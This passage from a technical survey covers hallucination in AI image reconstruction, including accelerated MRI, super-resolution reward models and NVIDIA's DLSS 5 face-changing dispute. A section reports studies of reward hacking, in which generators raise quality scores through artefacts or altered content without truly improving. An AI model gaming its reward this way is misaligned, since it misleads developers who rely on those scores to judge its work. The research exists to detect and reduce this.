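When two different images fit the same measurement, half the distance between them is a lower limit on the worst possible reconstruction error. A doctor can also compare the two images. If only one shows a cyst, the measurement cannot determine whether the patient has one, however convincing the reconstruction looks.

In a test with handwritten digits, this distance predicted hallucinations well. No two digits in the collection shrank to exactly the same small picture, so without noise the distance was zero. A network trained on noise-free pictures did not hallucinate in the first 100 test images, even though its training set had no 1s, 3s or 4s. With more noise, more digits could have produced the same small picture, and hallucinations became more common.

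The search is much harder for real scans. Among more than 16,500 brain slices, the researchers found no two whose accelerated measurements were close enough to confuse. Anatomy varies so much that even a collection many times larger might not contain a match. For satellite images, they cut 179 pictures into more than 100,000 small patches, many of which did have matches. For one patch of forest, the algorithm found that farmland would fit the same measurement. A distance of zero for a patch is only weak reassurance, because the collection may have lacked a second match.

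Iagaru and colleagues suggest that radiologists use the blending technique from the MRI experiments to test a single suspicious detail, for example by covering a cyst with ordinary tissue while barely changing the measurements. If the edited scan looks realistic and the cyst is gone, the measurements do not show whether the patient has one. If the edit leaves an obvious smear, the cyst must have left a trace in the data, so radiologists can trust the reconstruction on that point. In a satellite picture, the researchers could change buildings from good condition to bad without affecting the measurement, but trying to remove a group of houses only blurred them. The test works only for known, linear forward models, and someone has to suspect the detail first.

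### A scanner in clinical use

The clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost by Hakim and colleagues in the *American Journal of Neuroradiology* shows that images can be rated as acceptable quality without being faithful. According to results quoted by Iagaru and colleagues, the accelerated brain scans had good or fair quality in 94.5% of cases, but 84.8% of the sequences had new artefacts. If both percentages refer to the same sequences, at least 79% had both acceptable quality and a new artefact.

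The summary figures also don't show where the problems were. Anatomy was less clear in the hippocampus, the brainstem and the cerebellum, and existing artefacts became more pronounced in 27.3% of sequences. In the two patients whose artefacts could have been mistaken for disease, the accelerated images looked slightly better overall than the standard ones, with less noise. Other sequences from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D images, showed that there was no lesion. A hospital that accelerated every sequence in the same way might be less able to rule out false lesions like these.

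Reducing noise can make errors harder to notice. The scanner's maker, Siemens Healthineers, tells users that with an older reconstruction method, faster scans produce visible clouds of noise where the data are weakest. These clouds show radiologists which parts of the image to distrust. Deep Resolve removes them, so the weak regions are no longer obvious, although they may have lost detail through blurring. Haller et al. (2025), in *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use*, warn that at very high acceleration, images can show false lesions or omit real ones.

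Task-based evaluation is the alternative to rating images. Readers or programs use the images for their intended purpose, and researchers compare the results with the right answer or with results from a trusted scan. In *Enhancing Hippocampal Subfield Visualization Through Deep Learning Reconstructed MRI Scans*, Clodi, Bender and colleagues (2025) used a program to outline parts of the hippocampus in 36 people, on scans with and without Deep Resolve Boost. The hippocampus is one of the regions where Hakim and colleagues found the anatomy less clear. *Multidisciplinary, Clinical Assessment of Accelerated Deep-Learning MRI Protocols* concerns whether doctors can see remaining tumour on scans of 33 patients who have just had brain surgery.

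In *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases*, Asari, Yasaka and colleagues (2025) had three readers look for tumours that had spread to the brain in 47 patients. The software reconstructed each scan with and without super-resolution, and the readers detected tumours better with it. Both images came from the same scan, so a faster acquisition cannot explain the difference, whereas it could in the Deep Resolve Boost study. However, both versions used deep learning, so the comparison would not reveal an error they shared.

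A task-based test has to count false alarms as well as detected lesions, because a program that painted bright spots all over the brain would help readers mark every real metastasis, along with many that did not exist. The test also needs many patients. If a study of 47 people found no false lesions, the true share of patients with one could still be as high as about 6%. Scores for a whole image take seconds to compute, while a study large enough to rule out a rate of one patient in 100 would need about 300 patients and a reliable diagnosis for each.

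## Quality scores and human preferences as rewards

Automatic scores such as MUSIQ and CLIP-IQA can be computed from the output image alone, so developers can use them as rewards to train a model as well as to test it. Developers first used scores as rewards for chatbots and text-to-image models. In super-resolution, they usually use them to fine-tune a model that already works.

### Training on a score

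A reward model is a network that takes an image and returns a number. Some, like MUSIQ, learn from people's quality ratings. Others learn from choices. People look at two images, a and b, and pick the better one, and training adjusts the reward r to fit

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

If a's reward is 1 higher than b's, the formula predicts that people will choose a 73% of the time.

Developers can then train the image generator in several ways. Reinforcement learning needs only the numerical rewards. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular version, the generator produces several outputs from the same input, and the program compares each reward with the group's average. If four outputs have rewards of 2, 3, 3 and 4, training makes the output with a reward of 4 more likely and the one with a reward of 2 less likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs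 of images and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Because the scorer is itself a neural network, gradient methods can calculate how each pixel would have to change to raise the score, then work back through the generator to adjust its weights.

A generator trained this way can drift towards strange images that happen to score well. A common safeguard is to subtract a penalty for leaving the original model, so that training maximises

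E[r(x̂)] − β · KL(p_new ‖ p_old)

Here p_old and p_new are the distributions of outputs for a given measurement before and after fine-tuning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p_new / p_old) over the new outputs, and it is zero if nothing has changed. The best possible result is

p_new ∝ p_old · exp(r/β)

If the original model samples from the posterior and the reward depends only on the output, the extra factor exp(r/β) in effect changes the prior. The fine-tuned model then behaves as if high-scoring scenes had been more common in its training data.

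The licence plate shows what this can do. Suppose a scorer gives a crisp 8 a reward 1 point higher than a crisp 0 or 1, perhaps because an 8 has more edges. The table shows how often a perfect posterior sampler would print each digit after fine-tuning, for the smudged photograph and for the clearer one from the earlier example:

| Photograph | β | 0 | 1 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smudged | no reward | 50% | 25% | 25% |
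| Smudged | 1 | 35% | 17% | 48% |
| Smudged | 0.25 | 3% | 2% | 95% |
| Clearer | no reward | 6% | 91% | 3% |
| Clearer | 1 | 6% | 86% | 8% |
| Clearer | 0.25 | 2% | 35% | 63% |

With the weaker penalty, the program prints an 8 in most runs even when the photograph strongly favours a 1.

### What a scorer misses without the scene

A scorer that receives only the output cannot detect this error. In *Augmenting Perceptual Super-Resolution via Image Quality Predictors*, Zhang, Rangrej and colleagues compared automatic scores with people's judgements. One scorer, MUSIQ, picked the same image as most people in 83% of test pairs, so it is a reasonable guide to what looks good. They then tested it on artificially enhanced photographs that people had marked as better than, similar to or worse than the original. In 95% of the 1,270 sets with at least one image marked worse, MUSIQ ranked such an image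 above one marked similar. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some artefacts may be unrecognisable without a reference image.

The *VHA* study asked 200 people to rate hallucination by comparing enlarged photographs with the true images. Their ratings had a rank correlation of −0.01 with MUSIQ scores across 540 outputs. Training a model to raise its MUSIQ score therefore gives it practically no information about whether its details are real.

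Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two enlarging networks by passing gradients through MUSIQ. Without restraint, the outputs developed fine, regular artefacts, much like those of an adversarial attack, a small change to an image computed to fool a network. The artefacts disappeared when the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA, but accuracy still suffered. In one case, PSNR fell from 21.5 to 21.1 decibels while MUSIQ rose from 65.9 to 72.7. The best reference image for each test scene had an average MUSIQ of 69.6. A network that reproduced those references perfectly would have had the same average, so the points above it must come from something the references do not show.

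Roy Dipta, Sarwar and Parvez (2026), in *OracleZoom*, tested a different penalty for leaving the original model. Their program zooms in repeatedly, enlarging part of its own output fourfold each time, and has a true image only for the first step. For the second step, they rewarded a quality score Q and penalised any departure from the original model:

loss = −λ₁ · Q(x̂) + λ₂ · ‖z − z₀‖² + other terms

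Here z is the model's compressed version of its output, and z₀ is what the original model would produce from the same input. Two AI judges compared the 16-fold zooms with the matching part of the true photograph. They flagged nearly every zoom as hallucinated when the method was trained without the penalty, and 45% with the complete method, about the same as for the original model. So the penalty kept the reward from making hallucination worse, but a penalty of this kind cannot correct errors the original model already makes.

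One of the other terms did use the scene, by shrinking each 16-fold zoom and comparing it with the true image at fourfold enlargement. When Roy Dipta and colleagues removed this term, the hallucination rate rose to 59%.

### Reward hacking in text-to-image models

Raising a score without improving the quality it stands for is called reward hacking. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned Janus-Pro, a model that draws pictures from written prompts, with four different rewards:

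- HPS, a scorer trained on people's preferences between images
- Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for the objects named in the prompt
- ORM, a multimodal language model that judges whether the image matches the prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO together

Each reward mainly improved its own score and closely related ones. HPS produced glaring colours, and its scores began to collapse after about 1,200 training steps. Grounding DINO and ORM led to simpler, less varied scenes built around a single object. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO made training steadier, but the colours were still unrealistic. Under all four rewards, the pictures contained broken structures, such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

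Hong and colleagues then tested eight existing scorers on 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one containing an artefact. Counting ties as half, the best scorer rated the clean image higher in 68% of pairs, HPS in 53%, and MANIQA, a quality score, in only 39%. Rewards like these would do little to discourage a generator from drawing artefacts such as an extra arm.

Their remedy, ArtifactReward, asks a vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts and uses the probability of "no" as an additional reward. To make the answers more accurate, the researchers had a program repeatedly rewrite the question, using about 200 example images, and left the model's weights unchanged. ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 80% of the pairs. When they added it to HPS, realism rose from 0.45 to 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the aesthetic score fell from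 0.61 to 0.55. These scores came from GPT-4o, which was not one of the reward models.

GPT-4o's scores also show that reward hacking can accompany real improvement. For the smaller of two Janus-Pro models, all four rewards improved realism even without ArtifactReward. The larger one was more realistic to begin with, at 0.55, but HPS lowered its score to 0.47 and the detector lowered it to 0.52. A reward that improves a weak model may therefore still harm a better one.

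Much of this should carry over to restoration, where developers use some of the same quality scores. But a text-to-image model doesn't have to match a particular scene. Any realistic cow satisfies the prompt "a photo of a cow", whereas someone enlarging a photograph of their own cow wants the result to show that cow. ArtifactReward would penalize a fifth leg but not a different cow. However, restoration developers have evidence that text-to-image training lacks. They always have the measurement and often the true image, and they can build either into the reward.

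### Repairs for super-resolution

In *FinPercep-RM*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) blame reward hacking on scorers that reduce an image to one number and overlook small flaws. Their reward model also produces a map of local defects, and its overall score depends on that map. To train it, they made 30,000 images by pasting regions of enlarged photographs into the originals. They knew where each pasted region was and measured how flawed it was by comparing its pixels and visual features with the original.

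Using the full reward model from the start made training unstable. Training therefore began with plain CLIP-IQA and switched to stricter versions of the reward model as the generator improved. Without this gradual change, the generator's MUSIQ score on one test set was 72.0 instead of 73.5.

When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a generator called DiT4SR with plain CLIP-IQA as the only reward, CLIP-IQA rose, but LPIPS and the other quality scores got worse. Reinforcement learning, DPO and gradients through the scorer all gave poor results with this reward, so the optimisation method was probably not the main problem. Using FinPercep-RM as the reward improved every score. In a user study, people preferred the resulting model to the original DiT4SR in 79% of comparisons for realism and 77% for fidelity. These results are fairly convincing because neither LPIPS nor these users' judgements were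 part of the reward. However, FinPercep-RM receives only the output during fine-tuning. It has learned to recognise the usual flaws of enlarged photographs, so it may detect a distorted face, but probably not crisp stripes that run in the wrong direction.

*RefReward-SR* (Song, Quan and colleagues, 2026) also gives the scorer the small photograph. Annotators ranked the images in 4,699 sets of four by how well each matched the small photograph and how natural it looked. A vision-language model then learned to reproduce the rankings, scoring both the whole picture and crops of its main objects. It agreed with people 85% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another. When half of the images in each set came from unfamiliar models, agreement was 80%, compared with 59% for LPIPS.

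For fine-tuning, Song and colleagues combined this scorer with LPIPS and the DeQA quality score. Because a model trained on their scorer might learn to exploit it, they also asked 15 people to judge outputs for 20 photographs. The fine-tuned model won 72.7% of its comparisons, while the original won 60.2%. This study helps check for reward hacking, but it doesn't fully test faithfulness, because participants saw only the small photograph and two enlargements and could not tell when a sharp, plausible detail was wrong.

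Song and colleagues also removed parts of the reward one at a time. Without the LPIPS term, the only one that used the true image, fine-tuning raised LPIPS from the original model's 0.338 to 0.403. The outputs had moved further from the true images, even though the scorer still compared each output with the small photograph. The MUSIQ score was higher than with the full reward.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OARS*, vary the balance between fidelity and quality with the condition of the input. Their scorer estimates fidelity F, from 0 to 1, and the quality Q of the input and output, from 1 to 5. The reward is

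R = F · Q_in + F^(Q_in/7) · (Q_out − Q_in)

Suppose a good photograph has a quality of 4. Leaving it unchanged earns a reward of 4, while an output with a quality of 5 but a fidelity of 0.7 earns only 3.6. For a bad photograph with a quality of 1, a perfectly faithful output with a quality of 3 earns 3.0, but one with a quality of 4 and a fidelity of 0.7 earns about 3.6. The reward therefore favours the less faithful output when the original is bad. This makes sense for holiday photographs, since people want bad ones to improve more. For a blurred licence plate, fidelity should matter more, because the measurement gives the model the least information.

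*OARS* also reports severe reward hacking when reinforcement learning starts from a model already trained to enlarge images: the model's quality scores improved at the expense of content and structure. Zhao and colleagues therefore start from the general image generator instead, and add a stage that measures fidelity against the true image before any training that doesn't use a true image.

### Rewarding fidelity directly

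*Hallucination Score* describes fine-tuning that uses the true image throughout. GPT-4o's hallucination ratings would be slow to compute and hard to pass gradients through, so the researchers instead rewarded similarity between the output and the true image in the features of vision networks such as DINO. These features had tracked GPT-4o's ratings relatively well. The researchers also added a small MUSIQ reward to prevent blur. After 200 training steps with DINO features, SeeSR's average rating from GPT-4o rose from 2.99 to 3.85 out of 5, where 5 means little or no hallucination, and PASD's rose from 2.54 to 3.74. LPIPS improved for both models, but PSNR fell.

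The researchers also varied the weight of the MUSIQ reward. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 increased SeeSR's MUSIQ score from 63.8 to 73.4 but lowered GPT-4o's rating from 3.97 to 3.61. The effect was much larger when they replaced the DINO features with squared pixel error:

| SeeSR version | PSNR (dB) | MUSIQ | GPT-4o rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.7 | 68.7 | 2.99 |
| Pixel error only | 25.9 | 44.0 | 3.65 |
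| Pixel error, MUSIQ weight 0.001 | 26.1 | 51.0 | 3.38 |
| Pixel error, MUSIQ weight 0.005 | 25.6 | 75.0 | 1.61 |

The last version scored better than the original on both PSNR and MUSIQ, but according to GPT-4o, it hallucinated far more. Combining a closeness loss with a quality reward therefore does not ensure fidelity, even if both scores improve.

GPT-4o was only a partly independent judge in these experiments. It was not the reward, but the researchers had chosen the features for their agreement with it. Its ratings also favour blur, and a simple blurry enlargement scored 4.67, higher than any of the fine-tuned models. In the *VHA* study, DINO distance had a rank correlation of only 0.08 with people's hallucination ratings, though that test used a newer version of DINO and a different layer.

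Rocafort and colleagues also fine-tuned SeeSR with an extra loss term, the DINOv2 version of the fidelity score they had trained on human judgements. They evaluated the result with three similar scores based on other vision networks. These scores, where lower is better, fell from 0.434, 0.478 and 0.459 to 0.412, 0.456 and 0.436. PSNR rose from 20.7 to 21.1 decibels. In one example, the original SeeSR had turned a bride into a rock, and the fine-tuned version restored the bride.

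The three scores were trained on the same human judgements as the reward, so they may miss the same errors. PSNR, a more independent check, also improved. However, the comparison was with the original SeeSR, not with a copy given the same extra training without the fidelity score, so some of the improvement may come from the 65,000 additional training images. Raising the fidelity score's weight from 0.01 to 0.1 gave worse results and did not increase fidelity.

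LPIPS allows a rough comparison of these repairs. The first five rows use a test set of real photographs called RealSR, and the last uses Rocafort and colleagues' own test images:

| Reward | Model | LPIPS, before → after (lower is better) | MUSIQ, before → after | Other evidence on fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-IQA alone | DiT4SR | 0.319 → 0.332 | 68.1 → 66.8 | none |
| FinPercep-RM | DiT4SR | 0.319 → 0.302 | 68.1 → 70.9 | user study |
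| RefReward-SR, LPIPS and DeQA | C-FLUX | 0.338 → 0.320 | 68.7 → 71.7 | 15 people, shown the small photograph |
| RefReward-SR and DeQA | C-FLUX | 0.338 → 0.403 | 68.7 → 74.6 | none |
| DINO features and MUSIQ | SeeSR | 0.301 → 0.265 | 69.8 → 69.5 | GPT-4o |
| High-level fidelity score | SeeSR | 0.399 → 0.395 | not reported | three related scores |

The models and training data differ, so the table does not show which repair is best. LPIPS is also an uncertain guide to hallucination. It matched people's judgements well in Rocafort and colleagues' study, but its rank correlation with them was only 0.08 in *VHA*. The *VHA* researchers also fine-tuned a model, using a fast network's prediction of their hallucination score as the reward, and report that the score fell and image quality improved. The lower score is weak evidence because the model was trained on a prediction of it. A stronger test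 of any of these rewards would have people compare the fine-tuned outputs with the true images, as the participants in *VHA* did for existing models.

### The case for preference rewards

Song and colleagues point out that real reference images can contain noise, blur and other damage, and that a model trained to match them may learn to reproduce it. Zhang and colleagues used a collection in which people compared each of 20,193 original image patches with four artificially enhanced versions. In 94% of cases, the raters judged none of the four worse than the original. A reward based on appearance lets a model improve on flawed references.

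But an enhanced photograph can look better than the reference without being closer to the scene. Enhancement may remove camera noise, which makes the photograph more faithful, or add brick texture that was never in the scene, which makes it less faithful. People who see only the two photographs may prefer the enhanced one in both cases.

Pixel losses also penalise harmless differences, such as misplaced blades of grass. In Song and colleagues' tests, PSNR gave its lowest score to the image people liked least in only 9.5% of sets of four, compared with 25% for random guessing. Some of this disagreement reflects errors that don't matter to anyone, but some may reflect people's preference for crisp detail over blur, since the annotators had no labelled true image to check the detail against.

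Preference rewards can also give different weights to different kinds of error. *GDPO-SR* (2026) changes the balance between fidelity and visual quality depending on whether a region is smooth or textured, though it acknowledges that this rule is hand-designed. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes LRPO, a method for restoring damaged faces whose reward includes the person's identity as well as visual quality and the removal of damage. If the training set includes the true face, such a reward can penalise a sharp portrait of the wrong person, even when it matches the blurred photograph.

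## Supervision from a known scene

Training on a photograph of the true face can keep a model from drawing someone else, but the photograph shows that face from only one angle and in one light. Some developers have far more to train on, such as a hundred photographs of the same room or a video game engine that stores the shape and material of every surface.

### Fitting one scene to many photographs

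Multi-view reconstruction builds a three-dimensional model of a single scene from photographs with known camera positions. Let θ be all the numbers that describe the model, and let R(θ, cᵢ) be the picture a renderer draws of it from camera position cᵢ. Training adjusts θ to minimise the photometric loss, which compares each of these pictures with the real photograph yᵢ from the same position:

Σᵢ ‖R(θ, cᵢ) − yᵢ‖²

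This is a data-consistency loss with the renderer as the forward model. It is much stricter than the version for enlarging a photograph, because one scene has to match every photograph at once.

A neural radiance field, or NeRF, stores the scene in a network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. Gaussian splatting stores it as a large number of soft, translucent blobs, each with its own position, shape, colour and opacity. To draw a pixel, both methods add up the colours along the line of sight:

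pixel = Σₖ cₖ · αₖ · (1 − α₁) · … · (1 − αₖ₋₁)

Here cₖ is the colour of the kth thing on the line, αₖ is its opacity, and the remaining factors are the fraction of its light that gets past everything in front of it. A NeRF calculates α from the density. Gaussian splatting usually replaces the squared error with a mixture of absolute error and SSIM, but the principle is the same.

Suppose a line of sight crosses a thin curtain with an opacity of 0.5 and a brightness of 200, then hits a solid wall with a brightness of 100. The pixel's brightness is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 100 = 150. A bare wall with a brightness of 150 would fit this photograph just as well. But a second camera, off to one side, has an unobstructed view of the same spot on the wall and records 100, so the bare wall has a squared error of 2,500 in the second photograph. A bare wall could fit both photographs only if its colour changed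 with the viewing direction, which both methods allow in order to represent shiny surfaces. Each additional camera makes such a fit harder.

Where many photographs cover the same part of a scene, they supply the detail that a learned prior supplies in enlargement. The loss doesn't reward typical-looking scenes, so if someone photographs a six-fingered hand from all sides, the reconstruction will have six fingers.

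This supervision depends on accurate camera positions, a scene that stays still and plenty of overlap between the photographs. With too few photographs, training can place a patch of haze right in front of each camera. The haze reproduces that camera's photograph but looks like floating debris from anywhere else. Because the training loss is still low when this happens, researchers hold back some photographs for testing. Those photographs often come from the same walk through the scene as the training photographs, so they are easier to reproduce than the views a user may choose later.

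### Filling in what no camera saw

If no camera saw the back of a sofa, that surface affects no pixels in the training images, so its gradient is zero and training leaves a hole or a smear there. A generative model can fill in the missing area. For example, NVIDIA describes its Difix3D+ as an image diffusion model that removes artefacts from new views of reconstructed scenes.

Developers can also add cleaned-up pictures to the training photographs and fit the scene again, but minimizing the photometric loss then fits the scene to invented content as well as real content. Suppose one real photograph shows a spot on the wall with a brightness of 100, and three cleaned-up pictures show it at 160. With equal weights, minimizing squared error gives 145. If each generated picture has a tenth of the weight of a photograph, the result is about 114, so a low weight keeps the scene closer to what the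 cameras recorded.

Giving generated images a low weight doesn't protect the reconstruction where the real photographs recorded nothing, because the fit there depends only on the generated images. If one shows a door and another shows a window, the fit averages them into a blur, which is visibly wrong. If they all show a door, the reconstruction will contain a door that looks solid from every angle, even if the real scene has none. Agreement between views is strong evidence if they are separate photographs, but very weak evidence if one model generated them all.

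Some parts of the results can be much less accurate than others. When *FixAnything* cleaned up views of three-dimensional scenes five times, the quarter of the pixels that changed most had about 13 times the squared error of the quarter that changed least. A reconstruction program can also find the doubtful parts more simply, by working out which surfaces each camera saw. A virtual tour of a flat could then tint the surfaces that no camera saw. An invented window would matter much more to most buyers than an invented patch of carpet behind the sofa.

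### A renderer as the teacher

A game engine stores the whole scene, including the parts the camera can't see. For every frame, it can output G-buffers, extra images that record properties such as depth, surface normals (the direction each surface faces) and albedo (the share of light a surface reflects, whatever the lighting). It can also render the same moment twice, once crudely and once in detail, which gives a training pair whose target image is correct at every pixel. *Matrix-Game 4.0* (2026) describes a model trained on such pairs from Unreal Engine 5 to turn rough, low-polygon video into detailed video.

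Earlier versions of NVIDIA's DLSS, software that uses neural networks to make games run faster or look better, aimed to match references of this kind. According to the company's research overview, *DLSS 5*, they approximated images that would otherwise have taken more computation to render, so their realism could not exceed what the renderer could represent. DLSS 5 generates the final appearance without a reference. It is meant to use knowledge of the real world to add effects that games render poorly, such as light scattering under skin or through leaves.

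The overview lists four inputs to the model while a game is running:

- The current rendered frame, meaning the picture the engine would otherwise have shown.
- Motion vectors, which record how far the surface at each pixel has moved since the previous frame. They tell the model where to find the same piece of cheek as the head turns.
- Carried temporal state, which is information the model keeps from earlier frames. It never looks ahead, because the next frame depends on what the player does.
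- Artistic-direction values, which are settings that the game's developers choose.

The model is a one-step diffusion model that works directly on pixels. Many diffusion models work on a compressed version of the picture, which can damage fine detail such as small text. Using a single step saves time, but a one-step model trained with squared error alone would return a blurred average, so the training must include something else to make the output sharp. TechSpot's *Nvidia is giving developers more control over DLSS 5* (2026) reports that NVIDIA distilled the model from much larger generative systems, which generally means training a small network to imitate a large one. If so, the model may have learned to draw faces the way the larger systems do.

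Two other parts of the training bear on faithfulness. One is "consistency supervision from renderer-derived scene attributes". NVIDIA names colour, albedo, detailed lighting and surface normals as the engine data that the model learns to recognise. The overview gives no formula, but a natural version would be

‖g(x̂) − a‖²

where a is the engine's albedo picture and g is a network that estimates albedo from the output. For a matt surface, brightness is roughly albedo times light. A patch of skin with an albedo of 0.4 under a light of 200 has a brightness of 80. If the model brightens it to 120 by raising the light to 300, this loss stays at zero, as it should when the aim is better lighting. If the model raises the albedo to 0.6, it has repainted the skin. Both changes give the same 120, though, so g has to tell them apart from the surrounding pixels, and false content that passes for shading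 would go unpunished.

The other is training for stability from frame to frame, which presumably penalises differences between each output and the previous one after the motion vectors have lined them up. This should reduce flicker, but it doesn't penalise an invented detail that stays consistent between frames, such as a moustache the developers never gave the character.

The overview also describes the running model as deterministic, so identical inputs always produce the same output. NVIDIA contrasts this with ordinary diffusion models, which give ten different results for the same text prompt. A game needs that stability, but it means users can't rely on disagreement between runs as a warning.

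The overview reports no scores for faithfulness or realism. The figures in NVIDIA's launch article are frame rates, which don't measure whether a face stayed the same. They reach 370 frames per second at 4K on an RTX 5090. Peddie points out in *DLSS 5 moves AI into rendering* that the top figure includes sixfold frame generation, so the rate is about 62 frames per second before the generated frames are added. He also notes that NVIDIA had published no comparison in which only DLSS 5 was switched on and off.

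### The dispute over changed faces

When NVIDIA announced DLSS 5 in March 2026, it promised that the output would retain "the structure and semantics of the original scene". In one demonstration, Grace Ashcroft, a character in *Resident Evil Requiem*, seemed to be wearing a full face of make-up, although she appears to wear none in the game's opening scene. In another, a man in *Starfield* appeared to gain hair at his left temple.

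According to Notebookcheck's *Nvidia clarifies DLSS 5 infers on 2D screencaps plus motion vectors*, NVIDIA's Jacob Freeman answered questions from the YouTuber Daniel Owen by email. Freeman confirmed that the model receives a flat frame and motion vectors, infers materials from the frame, and works only with what is on the screen. Asked about the extra hair, NVIDIA answered that the underlying geometry was unchanged and that the demonstration was a very early preview. The geometry was indeed unchanged, but PC Gamer objected in *I really thought Nvidia's DLSS 5 was going to be smarter than this* that this hardly matters if the model paints something else over it. The magazine also worried that using one model to paint over every game's characters would make them look alike.

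NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the critics "completely wrong" and said developers would keep full artistic control, TechSpot reports. NVIDIA later put more emphasis on training, and in September it described the model as anchored to the frame because it had learned to recognise engine data. Some writers took this to mean that the model receives the data during play. Peddie, for example, lists albedo, normals, depth and roughness among the possible inputs. From March to the research overview, NVIDIA itself has consistently listed the frame and motion vectors as inputs, but no G-buffers, so the critics' description of the running model still seems right.

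The controls did change. In March, according to 80 Level, NVIDIA offered developers settings for blending, contrast, saturation and gamma, along with masks to exclude objects. PC Gamer noted that developers could turn the effect down but not ask for another pass without the lip gloss. Blending works like this:

final = (1 − w) · frame + w · generated

If the model raises the redness of the lips from 100 to 140, a weight of one half gives 120. The character then has half the added lipstick and half the improvement in skin lighting.

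By July, developers could choose from three separately trained models and adjust two sliders. Structure Intensity controls fine detail such as reflections and small shadows, and Tone Intensity controls broad lighting and colour. Setting the tone slider to zero keeps the exact colours of the engine's frame. This setting would probably remove lipstick, which tints the whole lip, but perhaps not eyeliner. Club386's *Nvidia unveils DLSS 5 game developer controls, stressing it respects artistic intent* (2026) found that the highest structure setting looked unflatteringly like AI-generated video. Developers can also apply separate settings to a character or a single prop.

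Of these controls, only masks offer a guarantee: where the effect is off, the player sees what the engine drew. Killian (2026), in *NVIDIA Details How DLSS 5 Developer Controls Tame AI Over-Rendering*, reports that the studio Visual Concepts uses a mask with a separate strength for each pixel in *NBA 2K27* to preserve the basketball players' likenesses. But someone has to notice a problem before masking it, and no artist can inspect every view that millions of players will see. Killian also reports that modders extracted the model from *NBA 2K27* and ran it in other games, where the developers had set no masks.

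NVIDIA released DLSS 5 with *NBA 2K27* on 3 September 2026, Pacific time, for its RTX 50 series cards and its streaming service. It also promised support for the older RTX 40 series, according to Tom's Hardware's *DLSS 5 officially launches inside NBA 2K27*. A model twice as fast followed in October (NVIDIA, *DLSS 5 Comes To Hogwarts Legacy & RTX Spark*, 2026). DLSS 5 has also arrived in *Hogwarts Legacy*, according to GamesRadar+'s *Official DLSS 5 support arrives in more games*. On 12 November, NVIDIA's *A New Dawn in the Cloud* (2026) listed *War Thunder* and *Where Winds Meet* as still to come.

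### Faithful to an authored scene

In a game, the scene is what the developers authored, and the engine's frame is a measurement of it made by the real-time renderer, which is an incomplete forward model. In *Oblivion Remastered*, Tom's Hardware saw DLSS 5 add shadows that a character's flowing hair should cast but the game's own lighting does not draw. The developers put the hair and the light there, so the version with the shadows is arguably more faithful to the scene than the original frame. A check for consistency with the frame would count the shadows as an error and give the best score to a model that changed nothing.

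However, developers also design the lighting. An artist may want a face in a horror game to look flat and grey. Artists also adjust their lights while looking at the engine's flawed output, so correcting a flaw can spoil an effect they built around it.

A studio could get a partial reference by rendering the same characters and lamps with slow, film-quality software. The render would show where the hair shadow falls, but not what the pores on a cheek look like if nobody modelled them. NVIDIA similarly argues that even tracing unlimited light rays would not make games photorealistic, because developers have already had to simplify the hair and skin. Club386 reports that Edward Liu, who directs the company's applied deep learning research, said it offers three models because there is no reference. Several results could make sense, so the developer has to choose.

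On this view, a result becomes part of the authored scene once the studio approves it. This is reasonable for frames someone has looked at. For the rest, it seems best to separate what the developers fixed from what they left to the renderer. They fixed the shape of a face, the colour of its lips and the words on a sign, and the engine has data on all of these. They mostly left the glow of light through an ear to whatever the renderer could manage. By this standard the glow is allowed, but Grace's make-up is a hallucination, even if some players prefer it.

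However, a bad result can still be faithful. DLSS 5 kept the comically exaggerated features of some *Oblivion* faces but gave them cinematic skin, a combination Tom's Hardware found off-putting.

A studio could easily test the make-up question by rendering one character twice, with and without lipstick, running both versions through the model and measuring how much of the difference survives. If the difference shrinks, the model is pulling faces towards the kind of face it learned in training. *NBA 2K27* depicts real players, so its studio could also compare frames with photographs of them, using a face-recognition network as Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad did for restored faces.

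### What training cannot supply

Suppose a dark patch of road in a frame could be wet or dry, and 70% of the training roads that look like this are wet. If wet is 1 and dry is 0, supervision from the engine teaches the model to estimate 0.7, with an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. More training on the same inputs cannot reduce this error. If the model has to draw a crisp road, its best choice is a wet one, which will be wrong 30% of the time. Giving the model the engine's material data would reduce the error to zero, because that data records which roads are wet.

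The same limit applies whenever two authored scenes produce identical inputs. Supervision can teach a model to make the best use of the information in the frame, but it can't supply information the frame lacks.

Frames vary in how much of the scene they leave out. PC Gamer complained that the model has no information about lamps outside the picture. But if the engine traces light rays, the frame's colours already include the glow of such a lamp. This fits NVIDIA's statement that ray-traced input gives much more accurate results. The state carried over from earlier frames might also help if the lamp, or a splash on the road, was recently in view. With simpler lighting and no such history, the model's output is a guess at what the frame leaves out.

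Grace's make-up looks like a different kind of failure. Critics could see from the ordinary frame that she seemed to wear none, so the frame contained most of the information, but a strong prior could still have outweighed it. If 80% of similar faces in the training data wore make-up, and the frame was twice as probable without make-up as with it, the posterior probability of make-up would be 67%. Better training could correct that without any new input. Giving the model an albedo picture during play would make the evidence almost conclusive, provided that training also penalised the model for ignoring it.

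Other systems do pass such data to the model. *DiffusionRenderer* describes a video diffusion model that receives geometry, materials and a map of the surrounding light. *Matrix-Game 4.0* cites a faster one, AlayaRenderer-Flash, which uses G-buffers and draws 31.5 frames per second at 832 by 448 pixels on a single H200 data-centre chip. A 4K frame has about 22 times as many pixels, and DLSS 5 has to produce it on a home graphics card that is also running the game. NVIDIA may therefore have left the buffers out partly to limit computation.

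## Training a model on its own outputs

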